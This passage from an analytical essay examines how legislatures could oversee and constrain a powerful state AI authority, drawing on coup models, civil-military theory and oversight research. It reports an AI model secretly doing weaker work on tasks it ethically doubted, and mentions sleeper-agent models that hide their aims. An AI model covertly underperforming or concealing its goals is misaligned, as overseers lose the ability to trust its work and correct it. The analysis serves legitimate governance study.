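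| Budget cut | Ministries cannot work without the service, or fees replace the lost money | A standby supplier, and a legal cap on fees and reserves |
| New statute or abolition | Ministries need years to leave, or a friendly president vetoes the law | An expiry date, and state ownership of the machines and the model |

Elected officials could regain some of their power by keeping control of at least one input the system needs. Electricity is the simplest to control, but turning it off would hurt the ministries as much as the board, so few people would believe the threat. A milder option is to keep the current machines running but refuse to buy the next generation of chips. The system would then fall behind its rivals over the following months, reducing the board's leverage without an outage.

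Access keys would give the most precise control. Engineers can build machines that load an encrypted model only after receiving a key, and a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can divide the key so that nobody holds all of it. For example, if the key is the number 7, it can be hidden in the line y = 7 + 3x, which meets the vertical axis at 7. Three people each receive one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do the same calculation with enormous numbers and a special kind of arithmetic.

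ICANN, which manages the internet's address system, uses a related arrangement for the key that authenticates the system's top level. It keeps the key at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California. At each site, seven volunteers from around the world hold the means of access, and at least three must attend before anyone can use the key.

A legislature could give one share of the AI authority's key to the board, one to the courts and one to the state auditor. The board could not restart the system after maintenance unless a judge or the auditor agreed. A minister could not seize the system without the help of two of the three, so the arrangement would limit the government as well as the board. It would therefore suit the legislature's original purpose better than a simple power of dismissal, which hands control to whoever wins the next election.

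Even with divided keys, a model must be unlocked to run, and someone with enough access to the machines might then copy it. The judge and the auditor would rarely know enough to evaluate a routine request, and could come to approve all of them. Most importantly, the keys would let outsiders stop the system but not operate it. If the ministries depended on it completely, the judge and the auditor would be as afraid to withhold their shares as legislators would be to cut the budget. The keys would constrain the board only if the state also kept an up-to-date copy of the model on machines the board did not control, with people who had practiced running it.

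## Oversight, exposure and the refusal of staff

Dismissal, budget cuts and divided keys all depend on someone noticing that an agency has done wrong. A judge who holds a share of the AI authority's key needs a reason to withhold it, and a legislator needs a reason to risk cutting the budget. That reason usually comes from people the agency has harmed or from its own staff. If neither group could see what the board was doing or object to it, the board could act freely even if nobody admired or feared it.

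### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to watch agencies. With "police patrols", legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, inspecting offices and holding hearings. With "fire alarms", they rely on citizens and interest groups to find problems, giving them access to agency information and letting them challenge decisions in court.

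McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer alarms to patrols. Magazinnik explains in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that they assumed members of Congress want credit with voters. A patrol takes up scarce time and may find problems that no voter cares about, while people who raise an alarm will be grateful for help.

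Alarms can also catch more mistakes than random checks. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets 20 badly wrong. A committee that checks 50 at random will find one bad decision on average, and has more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. If all 20 injured parties complain, the committee learns of every mistake without searching for them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress was not neglecting oversight and that agencies were highly accountable to it.

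Complaints can mislead, though, since a ministry that the AI authority turned away might exaggerate the harm to get a better place in the queue. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, note that lying takes an opportunity and a motive. Anyone who reports to a legislator has the opportunity, so legislators need to know something about the motive. They can believe an informant who has no reason to lie, and under some conditions they can learn from one who does.

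### Control through procedure

An alarm is useful only if politicians can respond to it. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast extended their 1987 argument that politicians often cannot respond, because an agency's action changes what each of them will vote for.

In a simple example, the two chambers prefer 3 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more use of the AI system by the armed forces. The chambers compromise on 5 when they create the AI authority, but the board runs the system at 6. The chamber that prefers 7 likes this better than the compromise, so it will block any return to 5. If the board goes as far as 9, both chambers want a change, but the chamber that prefers 7 can hold out for something better than 5. They will probably settle between 5 and 7, so even an agency that goes too far can move policy permanently.

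McCubbins and colleagues therefore want politicians to constrain agencies before they act. Legislators who know exactly what they want can write it into the statute, and those who don't can control how the agency decides. Under the strictest American procedure for making rules, an agency has to announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing at which opponents can question witnesses, and publish evidence for its choice. This takes a long time, which lets legislators hear from their constituents while the old policy still stands.

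Procedure also affects who wins. An American company must prove that a new drug is safe before selling it, but when McCubbins and colleagues wrote, the government had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before banning it. The first rule helped patients and the second helped manufacturers. Legislators can use rules like these to favor a group for years without deciding each case. McCubbins and colleagues call this stacking the deck.

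McCubbins and colleagues' main example is air pollution. A 1970 law let the Environmental Protection Agency make rules by a fairly simple process. Courts then required the agency to stop the air in clean areas from getting significantly worse, which they think Congress had not anticipated. Congress could not undo this because too many politicians liked the result. In 1977 it instead tried to protect itself from further surprises by making the agency keep a fuller written record and explain its rules more clearly.

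Tests have given the theory less support. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Steven Balla studied a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health program for older people, pays to physicians. He found that the agency in charge responded more to physicians who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to help. Balla concluded that inviting comments had not given Congress control, but not that Congress lacked influence. Agencies can also use procedure to their own advantage. Magazinnik describes Rachel Potter's example of contraception under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The more than 2,400 pages of legislation did not specify whether patients would have to pay for it, and the health department settled the question with a rule.

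A legislature could require the AI authority to give notice before changing its formal rules on access, and for those rules the requirement would probably work. But much of the board's power would lie in settings that an engineer could change in a minute, such as how readily a filter refuses a request or whose requests wait when the machines are busy. If the statute treated every setting as a rule, the board would need a hearing to adjust a filter during a cyberattack, but if no settings counted as rules, the board could use them to punish a ministry without giving notice.

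### Supporters who stay quiet

Carpenter and Krause argue that an agency with a strong reputation can bargain with politicians rather than simply obey them, because its audiences support it. *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* (Bertelli and Busuioc 2020) applies this point to oversight. The groups that legislators rely on to alert them to problems may side with the agency. A legislator who investigates it gains little credit and may make enemies, so nobody scrutinizes it closely, and its reputation can outlast its competence.

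Their clearest case is Britain's Financial Services Authority. Other countries copied its light-touch bank regulation until the 2008 financial crisis showed how badly it had underestimated the risks, and the government later abolished it. They also cite Susan Moffitt's research on the FDA, which sometimes consults public advisory committees on new drugs. It sends them the riskiest drugs, which are more likely to cause safety problems later, yet Congress is less likely to call the agency to a hearing about those drugs.

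A strong reputation can weaken oversight of an agency, including the agencies that Carpenter admired. An AI authority could escape oversight without being admired. Ministries that depended on its system might keep quiet for fear of slower service, as drug companies avoid criticizing the FDA while it reviews their products. Legislators would then hear no complaints and could not tell whether the ministries were content or afraid. The financial crisis turned the British regulator's admirers into critics, but a scandal would not necessarily expose an AI authority to criticism, because ministries that could not work without its system would still have reason to keep quiet.

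### What overseers would need to see

Fire-alarm oversight depends on injured people knowing who injured them. A company that fails to get a license knows which agency refused it, but a politician whose private messages appear online before an election may never learn whether a criminal, a foreign spy or the AI authority took them. In their research agenda *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) warn that a government's AI systems could act online without revealing that they belong to it.

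Even when people know that an agency works in secret, few press legislators to watch it. Bertelli and Busuioc cite Amy Zegart's explanation that Congress supervises the intelligence agencies weakly because voters give the subject little attention, interest groups are weak, and a member who spends months on it gains nothing at the next election. An AI authority that worked mainly for the armed forces would escape close supervision for the same reasons, whatever its system could do.

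Overseers who hear only some of the complaints may do harm. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996) studied politicians who take their cues from the media, interest groups and constituents, and found that uneven information leads to biased and inconsistent regulation. A ministry refused by the AI authority's board would know it and complain, but people whom a ministry spied on with the system's help would not know to complain. Legislators would hear about wrongful refusals and almost never about wrongful approvals, so they would push the board to approve more requests and believe they were supervising it well.

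Courts need a readable record of how an agency reached its decision. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, observe that agencies increasingly rely on AI to make and carry out policy, while the standards for giving reasons and for judicial review still assume human officials. A judge can question an official about why she cut off a ministry, but an AI system's explanation, however fluent, may not describe what actually produced the decision.

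AI may nevertheless leave a better record than people do. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than officials, because they often write out their reasoning and create records as they work, and other AI systems can scan those records for suspicious behavior. Officials can agree on something in conversation without leaving any record. But investigators may struggle to get the AI records, because contracts often forbid companies to keep any data from government users, and the only copy may belong to the agency under investigation. The records may also reach judges too late, since an AI system can finish a large operation before anyone asks a court to stop it.

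Overseers also need people who understand the work being overseen. In Lupia and McCubbins's account, legislators can inspect an agency themselves, rely on its own reports or ask an informed outsider. If they cannot learn from any of these which of the agency's actions are good and which are harmful, delegation becomes abdication, because they can still punish the agency but do not know when to do so.

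Legislators would have poor sources of information about the AI authority. They could inspect the system only on machines the board controlled, and the board would write its own reports. Few outsiders would have worked on a comparable model. If the system was far ahead of all others, it might be the best tool for checking its own work.

The history of the Atomic Energy Commission suggests that a legislature can overcome much of this. Few subjects were more secret than the bomb, yet the commission's overseers in Congress had their own experts and a legal right to information. Overseers would not need an equally powerful AI to answer most questions. They could check which ministries had access, who had asked for what, and whether the filters were stricter for one ministry than another. Working out the most dangerous thing the system could do would be much harder.

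This limits the claim that a decisive capability protects its holder whatever others think. The capability might make legislators afraid to act on what they learned, but it would not by itself stop them from learning it. If the statute gave outsiders no right of access, the board could hide whether its system was decisive or mediocre.

### Staff who leak, stall or refuse

Outsiders often learn of an abuse because an insider tells them, and sometimes an insider prevents one. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have legislators dragged out of the building and that he did not comply. Yoon has denied giving the order. Enough legislators got in to vote 190 to 0 against martial law about two and a half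 hours after Yoon declared it. Forethought thinks the commanders who refused orders probably prevented something much worse.

O'Keefe and colleagues list American scandals that conscientious employees and officers revealed to the public, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. They write that officials sometimes resist a president because the law protects employees who refuse to break it, because those who obey an illegal order may face prosecution under the next president, and because officials have their own moral and political commitments.

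Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups argues that AI labor could remove staff refusal as a check on leaders. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse to help. If AI systems could do all of this work, a strike or mass resignation would no longer constrain a leader. Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey leaders blindly by default, because others will press for systems that respect the law. But it worries about what leaders will get away with, especially in a crisis. In one of its scenarios, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which takes priority.

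Replacing staff with AI could make an abuse much less likely to be reported. Suppose an abuse requires the help of 100 engineers at the AI authority, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If 100 copies of a single AI system do the work instead, each with the same 1 percent chance, the chance of a report may be close to 1 percent, because the copies will tend to behave alike.

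Real engineers influence one another, so 63 percent is probably too high. Staff refusal is an unreliable check even without AI. Hoover's FBI employed thousands of people, but in 1971 burglars, not staff, exposed its spying on lawful protesters. Loyalty, secrecy rules and fear for their careers kept most agents quiet.

The board could weaken the check without replacing its whole staff by giving the AI system only the few tasks that someone might object to. O'Keefe and colleagues expect officials to do this, because engineers will design government systems to keep secrets.

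### How obedience could reduce autonomy

Civil servants who can refuse a dictator can also refuse an elected president who has done nothing wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly worry that AI will make the executive branch too responsive to the president. A president now oversees a large workforce whose members have their own motives. With capable AI agents, the president could instead command what they call "loyal robotic bureaucrats". An AI system that knew the president's preferences could apply them to small decisions at every level, which White House staff don't have time to do.

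If they are right, AI would reduce bureaucratic autonomy. Pinchot and Wiley could build up their bureaus because division chiefs had aims and allies of their own. If AI systems did the division chiefs' work, a department might have nobody whose aims differed from the president's.

AI could also change why politicians grant discretion. Sean Gailmard and John Patty's model assumes that government cannot match private salaries, so officials become experts only if they care about policy and can use their expertise to shape it. Politicians therefore have to grant discretion to get expertise. An AI system would not need this incentive, so a legislature could delegate a difficult task while allowing much less discretion.

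Some of this would be welcome, because voters choose a president partly to change what agencies do, and slow or hostile officials can get in the way. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that reasonable people disagree about how much friction is desirable. But in their agenda, published by Lawfare, they list signs that checks on the president are already under strain, including the mass firing of inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American departments.

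Whether AI makes agencies more or less autonomous depends on who sets the system's instructions. Developers commonly train a model to put rules from training first, then the standing instructions of its operator, then the requests of its user. A minister who used the AI authority's system would be only a user. The system might do everything the minister asked on an ordinary day, yet follow a standing instruction from the board, which the minister might never see, not to help anyone plan a cut in the board's powers.

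| Who sets the instructions | Who gains power | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|
| The president, for every department | The president | Career officials, and legislators who rely on them for information |
| The AI authority's board | The board | Its engineers, and the ministries that use the system |
| A private supplier | The company | The board and elected officials |
| The legislature, in a statute that courts enforce | The majority that passed the statute | Later governments that want something else |

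In the United States, AI would strengthen the White House if the president could dismiss the board's members and so take over their instructions to the system, but it would strengthen the board in a country that protected members from dismissal. Even a president who replaced the members might not fully control the AI, because the new members would need someone to confirm that the engineers had made any change they ordered to the standing instructions, and that nobody had trained the model to ignore it.

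### AI workers that do not simply obey

Both worries assume AI systems follow their instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI systems "may be perfectly obedient", but current systems are not. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work, without telling anyone, on some tasks it had ethical doubts about.

A board that gave its system a shady order might therefore get bad work in return. But this is a poor substitute for human refusal. Kwak could tell the public what the order was and why he disobeyed it. If a system secretly does bad work, a court or newspaper has nothing to examine. The system could also spoil lawful work that it wrongly judged to be unethical.

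The finding also weakens Forethought's hope that AI systems can audit one another. An AI auditor that quietly did a bad job could make overseers overconfident.

### Independent testing and wider access

Forethought's 2025 report recommends that several independent groups test AI systems and search for hidden loyalties by examining each model, its training data and its training code. To do this for the AI authority, a legislature could set up an evaluator with its own budget and a legal right to enter the data centers.

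The evaluator would have to test the system that ministries used, since the board could change the model or its instructions after a test. It would also have to recruit from the small group of people who understand such models, many of whom would be former or future colleagues of the board's engineers. Even a careful test can miss something. Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them.

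More than one branch of government could have access to the records. Forethought proposes that agencies log all their use of AI, that the law treat these logs as official records, and that software send suspicious entries to oversight bodies. It also proposes strengthening the GAO's ability to audit AI in national security. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could build systems that report some abuses to Congress automatically or comply with court orders by design. These ideas would reduce the board's control over what outsiders learn.

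Complete logs would also be a danger, because whoever held them could use them to pressure politicians, as Hoover did with his files. Deleting the logs would prevent this but destroy the evidence of what the board had done. A legislature could instead have the state auditor hold the logs of what ministries did with the system, and give legislators and judges a separate system whose logs the board never saw. The auditor would also need oversight, because it could misuse the logs it held.

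A second supplier would help with oversight as well as budget disputes. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies. If two systems from different developers reviewed the same access decisions, an auditor could start with the ones on which they disagreed. But developers use similar data and methods, so their systems may miss the same problems. A system much less capable than the board's might also fail to recognize a sophisticated abuse.

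Lawmakers could also require AI that refuses unlawful orders, which supporters call law-following AI. It would restore something like the check that the South Korean commanders provided, and it would not depend on one person's courage because every copy would have the same training. Forethought lists open questions, such as which laws the system should follow and how it should judge whether an action would probably break one. Lawyers often disagree about whether an action is legal, and a system that refused every doubtful order would be useless in an emergency. Forethought also concedes that safeguards could slow a government's adoption of AI while its foreign rivals continue adopting it.

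A leader who controlled the model's training could remove the rule or change what the system took the law to be. Divided keys could help here too, if a judge or the auditor had to agree before the board changed the model's rules. Someone would also have to settle disputed cases quickly. If the board settled them, it could teach the system that an order from a new government was unlawful, and the system's refusal to obey would then protect the board.

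## Why a body too strong to punish might still obey

Most armies could overthrow their governments, but most never try. The AI authority might be similar. Even if its system made dismissal, budget cuts and new statutes too damaging to use, the board would still have to decide whether to defy an elected government.

Scholars of civilian control of the military have thought hardest about whether to obey, because soldiers have the means to refuse any order. The political scientist Peter Feaver, quoted in the Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*, says the basic problem is that a state needs a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask but obedient enough to do only what they authorize.

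### Working and shirking

*Armed Servants* (Feaver 2003) treats civilians as principals and the military as their agent. Soldiers "work" when they try their best to do what civilians want, and "shirk" when they pursue their own goals. Shirking is usually subtler than mutiny. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens 2003) counts foot-dragging and leaks to the press that undercut a policy. Generals who dislike a mission can also exaggerate what it would cost, as a dishonest mechanic does with a repair.

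Civilians first choose how closely to monitor soldiers. Audits, inspections and detailed orders take time and expertise, and soldiers dislike them, so civilians can offer lighter supervision as a reward. The soldiers then decide whether to work or shirk. Their choice depends on how much their wishes differ from the civilians', how likely they are to be caught, and how likely civilians are to punish them. According to *Agency Theory*, a journal article that applies Feaver's book to African democracies, most principal-agent models assume punishment is automatic. Feaver drops this assumption because many coups began when a government tried to discipline its officers.

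A simplified version shows why this matters. Suppose the government orders the AI authority to give a ministry full access to its system, and the board would gain 20 by quietly giving it less. Dismissal and a budget cut would cost the board 100. The board compares its gain with

expected cost = chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × 100

| Chance of punishment if detected | Expected cost if overseers detect half of all defiance | Expected cost if they detect all of it |
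|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40: the board obeys | 80: the board obeys |
| 30% | 15: the board defies | 30: the board obeys |
| 10% | 5: the board defies | 10: the board defies |
| 0% | 0: the board defies | 0: the board defies |

Closer monitoring can make up for some loss of the power to punish, but once the chance of punishment falls below 20 percent, even perfect monitoring does not make the board obey.

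Owens uses Feaver's theory to explain American experience. In 1951, during the Korean War, the unpopular President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, a popular hero, for insubordination. Officers concluded that civilians would punish shirking, and for decades they mostly worked rather than shirked. In the 1990s the military shirked despite close civilian monitoring, because officers disagreed more with civilians and President Clinton was in a weak position to punish them. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare MacArthur's case with that of General Colin Powell, who helped defeat Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Clinton did not dismiss Powell. Owens was defending Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld against complaints from officers, so he had a reason to interpret their leaks as shirking.

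MacArthur commanded an army in the middle of a war, but when Truman dismissed him, he handed over his command and went home. Feaver writes that the power to punish rests on "the willingness of the military to be punished", and he limits his theory to armed forces that see themselves as the civilians' agents. For a very strong body, then, the chance of punishment in the table partly measures the body's own willingness to accept it. For example, a board is easy to punish by dismissal only if its members would leave rather than change the passwords.

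The theory allows for obedience without fear. Feaver assumes that soldiers value their honor as well as autonomy and particular policies. If the AI authority's members would feel disobedience as a loss of 25, they would obey in every row of the table, including the last.

### A guard that still has to face the enemy

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to replace it. This is the guardianship dilemma, and the traditional conclusion is that dangerous enemies make coups more likely, because they force governments to build strong armies. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) argues that this overlooks the fact that the new rulers still have to fight the enemy after a coup. When soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, for instance, the rebellion in the north continued.

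In their model, a general's strength, S, combines skill and resources. The ruler's guards have strength 1, and the enemy has strength T. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength. A loyal general who beats the enemy keeps a benefit, b, from the existing order. A disloyal general loses an amount, c, and must beat both the guards and the enemy to win the prize of 1.

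Value of loyalty = b × S/(S + T)

Value of a coup = S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c

McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with b = 0.25 and c = 0.30, which we can use to work out how a general with a strength of 4 would behave.

| Enemy's strength | General's chance of beating the enemy | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
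| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty |

Against the stronger enemy, the general's chance of surviving to enjoy either reward falls from 80 to 50 percent. The losses from staging the coup stay the same, so the coup becomes worth less to the general than loyalty.

A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can always prevent a coup by adjusting the general's resources. In this example, against an enemy of strength 4, the ruler wants a general of strength 4, who will be loyal. Against an enemy of strength 1, the ruler would like a general of strength 3 but has to stop at about 2.2 to prevent a coup, which leaves the country less well defended.

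The ruler limits resources but still hires the best general available, because an incompetent one would waste whatever the ruler provided. As evidence, McMahon and Slantchev traced what happened to 27 Iraqi commanders after the war with Iran. Saddam Hussein kept or promoted 19 of them, although peace had made capable generals more dangerous to him. The evidence is only suggestive, since the fate of four others is unknown. A legislature that followed the same logic would hire excellent engineers for the AI authority and restrict its computing power.

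The ruler has a problem when only the general knows how strong the enemy is. If the ruler believes the enemy's strength is 4 when it is really 1, the general receives enough resources to make a coup worthwhile. If the ruler believes it is 1 when it is really 4, the general stays loyal but has only a 35 percent chance of beating the enemy, compared with 50 percent for a properly equipped general.

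This problem would be severe for the AI authority, because ministers would depend on the board for much of what they knew about foreign AI systems. The board could exaggerate a rival country's capabilities to obtain more chips than it needed for defense. Unlike the ministers, it would then know that it had little to fear from abroad.

McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found that coups are less likely during wars and international crises. That fits their model, but there are other explanations. Officers at the front have fewer opportunities to plot, for example, and a crisis may make it easier for a ruler to promise them money.

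Paine raises a more serious difficulty in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. Soldiers can also betray a ruler by declining to stop an uprising, and because competent armies often survive a change of regime, they may have little reason to save the old one. McMahon and Slantchev's general gets nothing if the enemy wins, but an AI authority might do well under new rulers, who would probably want its system to keep running. Its board might fear a foreign conqueror but not a domestic movement against the government.

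### The price of loyalty

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, ask what it costs to keep soldiers loyal. In their model, a rich elite builds an army to repress the poor, and a new democracy may later inherit it. The democracy can prevent a coup by paying each soldier at least

w = β/(1 − β) × γ × (M − A)

Here γ is the chance that a coup would succeed, M is a soldier's yearly income under military rule, and A is what the same person would get as an ordinary citizen of a democracy. β measures how much soldiers value next year's income compared with this year's.

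Suppose β is 0.8, M is 10 and A is 2. The pay needed to prevent a coup is then 32γ per soldier, where γ is the coup's chance of success. That comes to 3.2 for a 10 percent chance and 9.6 for a 30 percent chance. The government cannot pay more than 10, which is what soldiers would get if they ran the country and taxed it as heavily as possible, so no wage it can afford prevents a coup with more than about a 31 percent chance of success.

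Loyalty is so expensive because the government cannot make believable promises. The new democracy has no use for an army of repression, and soldiers expect it to disband them as soon as it can. The government therefore has to compensate them immediately for every year of military rule they would give up. McMahon and Slantchev doubt this part of the theory. They point out that no government can disband an army overnight, so the continuing danger of a coup should give it a reason to keep paying.

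Foreign enemies also encourage loyalty in this model, but they do so by making the government need its army, so soldiers can believe its promises of future pay. If the foreign threat has a 20 percent chance of disappearing each year, soldiers expect to keep their jobs for longer, and the threshold in the example rises from 31 to 56 percent.

The commitment problem complicates the case for building a substitute for the AI authority's system. If a legislature started building one after ten years of dependence, the board would see that it was soon to become dispensable. The board's leverage would be greatest then, and its members would have a reason to use it before it disappeared. A legislature could avoid this by funding a second supplier from the beginning, so that the board never had a monopoly to defend.

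Better prospects for the losers also make obedience more likely. If A were 8 instead of 2, the required pay would be only 8γ, which the government could afford even if a coup were certain to succeed. The Atomic Energy Commission's weapons scientists had little reason to fight its abolition because they kept their work. The AI authority's engineers might accept a reorganization if they expected to keep good jobs.

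### If one system could beat every opponent

McMahon and Slantchev assume that the same forces are equally useful against the government and the enemy. They admit that this does not fit all military spending, since submarines do little to help a coup. It fits AI rather well, because a system that could find weaknesses in a foreign army's network could also find them in a ministry's.

Their claim that a strong enemy deters disloyalty is less likely to hold if the system is decisive. In the example, as the general's strength grows, the enemy must be about one and a half times as strong to keep the general loyal, so a foreign rival with an equally good system would not be enough. If the general had more to lose, with b at 0.5 instead of 0.25, an enemy about two thirds as strong as the general would be enough. An AI authority whose members valued their positions would therefore be easier to deter,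 but fear of foreigners would not restrain it if its system easily outmatched every rival.

The theory of Acemoglu and colleagues is equally discouraging. A decisive capability would make a takeover so likely to succeed that pay could not prevent it, unless the board's members would do nearly as well after giving up power.

Both models are about seizing the government, though, and the AI authority could disobey without doing that. A board that ignored one instruction would not have to defeat anyone's guards or run the country afterward. It would risk less and gain less, so Feaver's model describes its choice better. The dangers of a coup may do little to deter a board from quietly shirking for years.

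### Reasons to obey that do not depend on fear

Many officials, perhaps including those who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, obey because they think elected politicians are entitled to make decisions, even bad ones. Feaver writes in *Armed Servants* that civilians "have the right to be wrong". *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each armed service to Feaver's account of monitoring and punishment.

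This kind of belief could restrain even a board that nobody could punish, but it is hard to rely on. *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver, 2025) finds that thirty years of American experience show both the importance of norms and the strain that civilian leaders' right to be wrong puts on military professionals. *Defining the Civil-Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law and Practice* (Maurer, 2026) adds that people often mistake habits and traditions for norms, which leaves presidents and officers unsure what to expect of each other. A new AI authority would start with no traditions.

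Its members might also hold the wrong principles. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, a review of Donnithorne's book on service cultures, warns that officers who act on their principles can still produce bad policy. Suppose the board's founders taught its staff that their duty was to protect the public from misuse of AI. Conscientious staff might then be the first to defy a new government's order if they thought it reckless.

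Disagreement inside the board would also restrain it. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal to the troops, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days.

Suppose the AI authority has seven members and needs four votes to defy the government. If each member has a 30 percent chance of favoring defiance and they decide independently, the board will defy the government about 13 percent of the time, while a single director with the same views would do so 30 percent of the time. If each has a 70 percent chance, the board will defy it about 87 percent of the time. A board therefore makes defiance less likely only when each member is more likely to oppose it than favor it. Members appointed at different times by different governments would be less likely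 to agree. Staff could also refuse to help, as long as the system still needed them.

Foreign governments and suppliers can punish a body that its own state cannot. *Agency Theory* argues against Feaver that regional organizations give weak governments some power over their armies. The Southern African Development Community sent troops into Lesotho in 1998 in response to a suspected coup. The African Union acted against Mauritania's membership after a coup in 2005, but this did not reverse the coup. In Emerson's terms, the AI authority would depend on whoever supplied its chips. Allies might refuse to sell it more if its board had defied the government, although its existing machines would keep working.

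### Being accepted after winning

A body that wins by force still needs other people to cooperate. In March 1920 a brigade of German soldiers occupied Berlin and installed the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled, workers went on strike across the country, senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up in less than a week, although his soldiers still held the capital.

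In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the cost of a coup can reflect the existing government's legitimacy, so a coup costs more against a government that people accept as lawful. In their example, a general with a strength of 4 who faces a weak enemy chooses a coup when it costs 0.30. If public support for the government raises the cost to 0.45, the value of a coup falls from 0.34 to 0.19. Loyalty is worth 0.20, so the general stays loyal.

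Reputation still limits an agency that has material leverage. The AI authority could cut off the tax office, but it could not make taxpayers, judges and civil servants treat its board as their lawful government. An agency with the kind of reputation Carpenter describes might win that acceptance more easily, so admiration could make a powerful board more dangerous as well as more careful. Nicholas Biddle of the Second Bank lost that acceptance when he cut lending.

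The need for acceptance does much less to restrain defiance that is harder to see. If the board slowed one ministry's requests and blamed a technical fault, the public would have nothing to reject. Acceptance would also matter less if AI systems could collect taxes and run offices without officials like those who ignored Kapp.

### Whether restraint outlasts the people in charge

The system would still exist after the founders of the AI authority retired, but their successors might not share their scruples. If each new board has a 95 percent chance of respecting the government's right to decide, regardless of what earlier boards were like, the chance that ten boards in a row do so is about 60 percent.

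Governments founded by victorious rebels tend to last. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine attribute this to power-sharing between the leader and the military commanders. The two sides can trust each other's promises because they fought a long war together. This source of restraint depends on particular people, because successors who did not fight in the war lack that history.

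Restraint can survive a change of personnel if an organization keeps teaching it. Every officer who served under Truman has left the American armed forces, and their successors still accept dismissal by the president. Academies, promotion rules and military law have passed the norm on. The norm can also weaken. Owens argued that officers had grown used to weak civilian control in the 1990s and that changing their habits would take time.

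*Agency Theory* argues that in new democracies, teaching soldiers professional values is a long-term strategy, and governments need working methods of monitoring and punishment sooner. The AI authority would have the same problem, because ministries could come to depend on its system within a few years, before the board had trained and promoted a generation of officials who saw obedience as part of the job.
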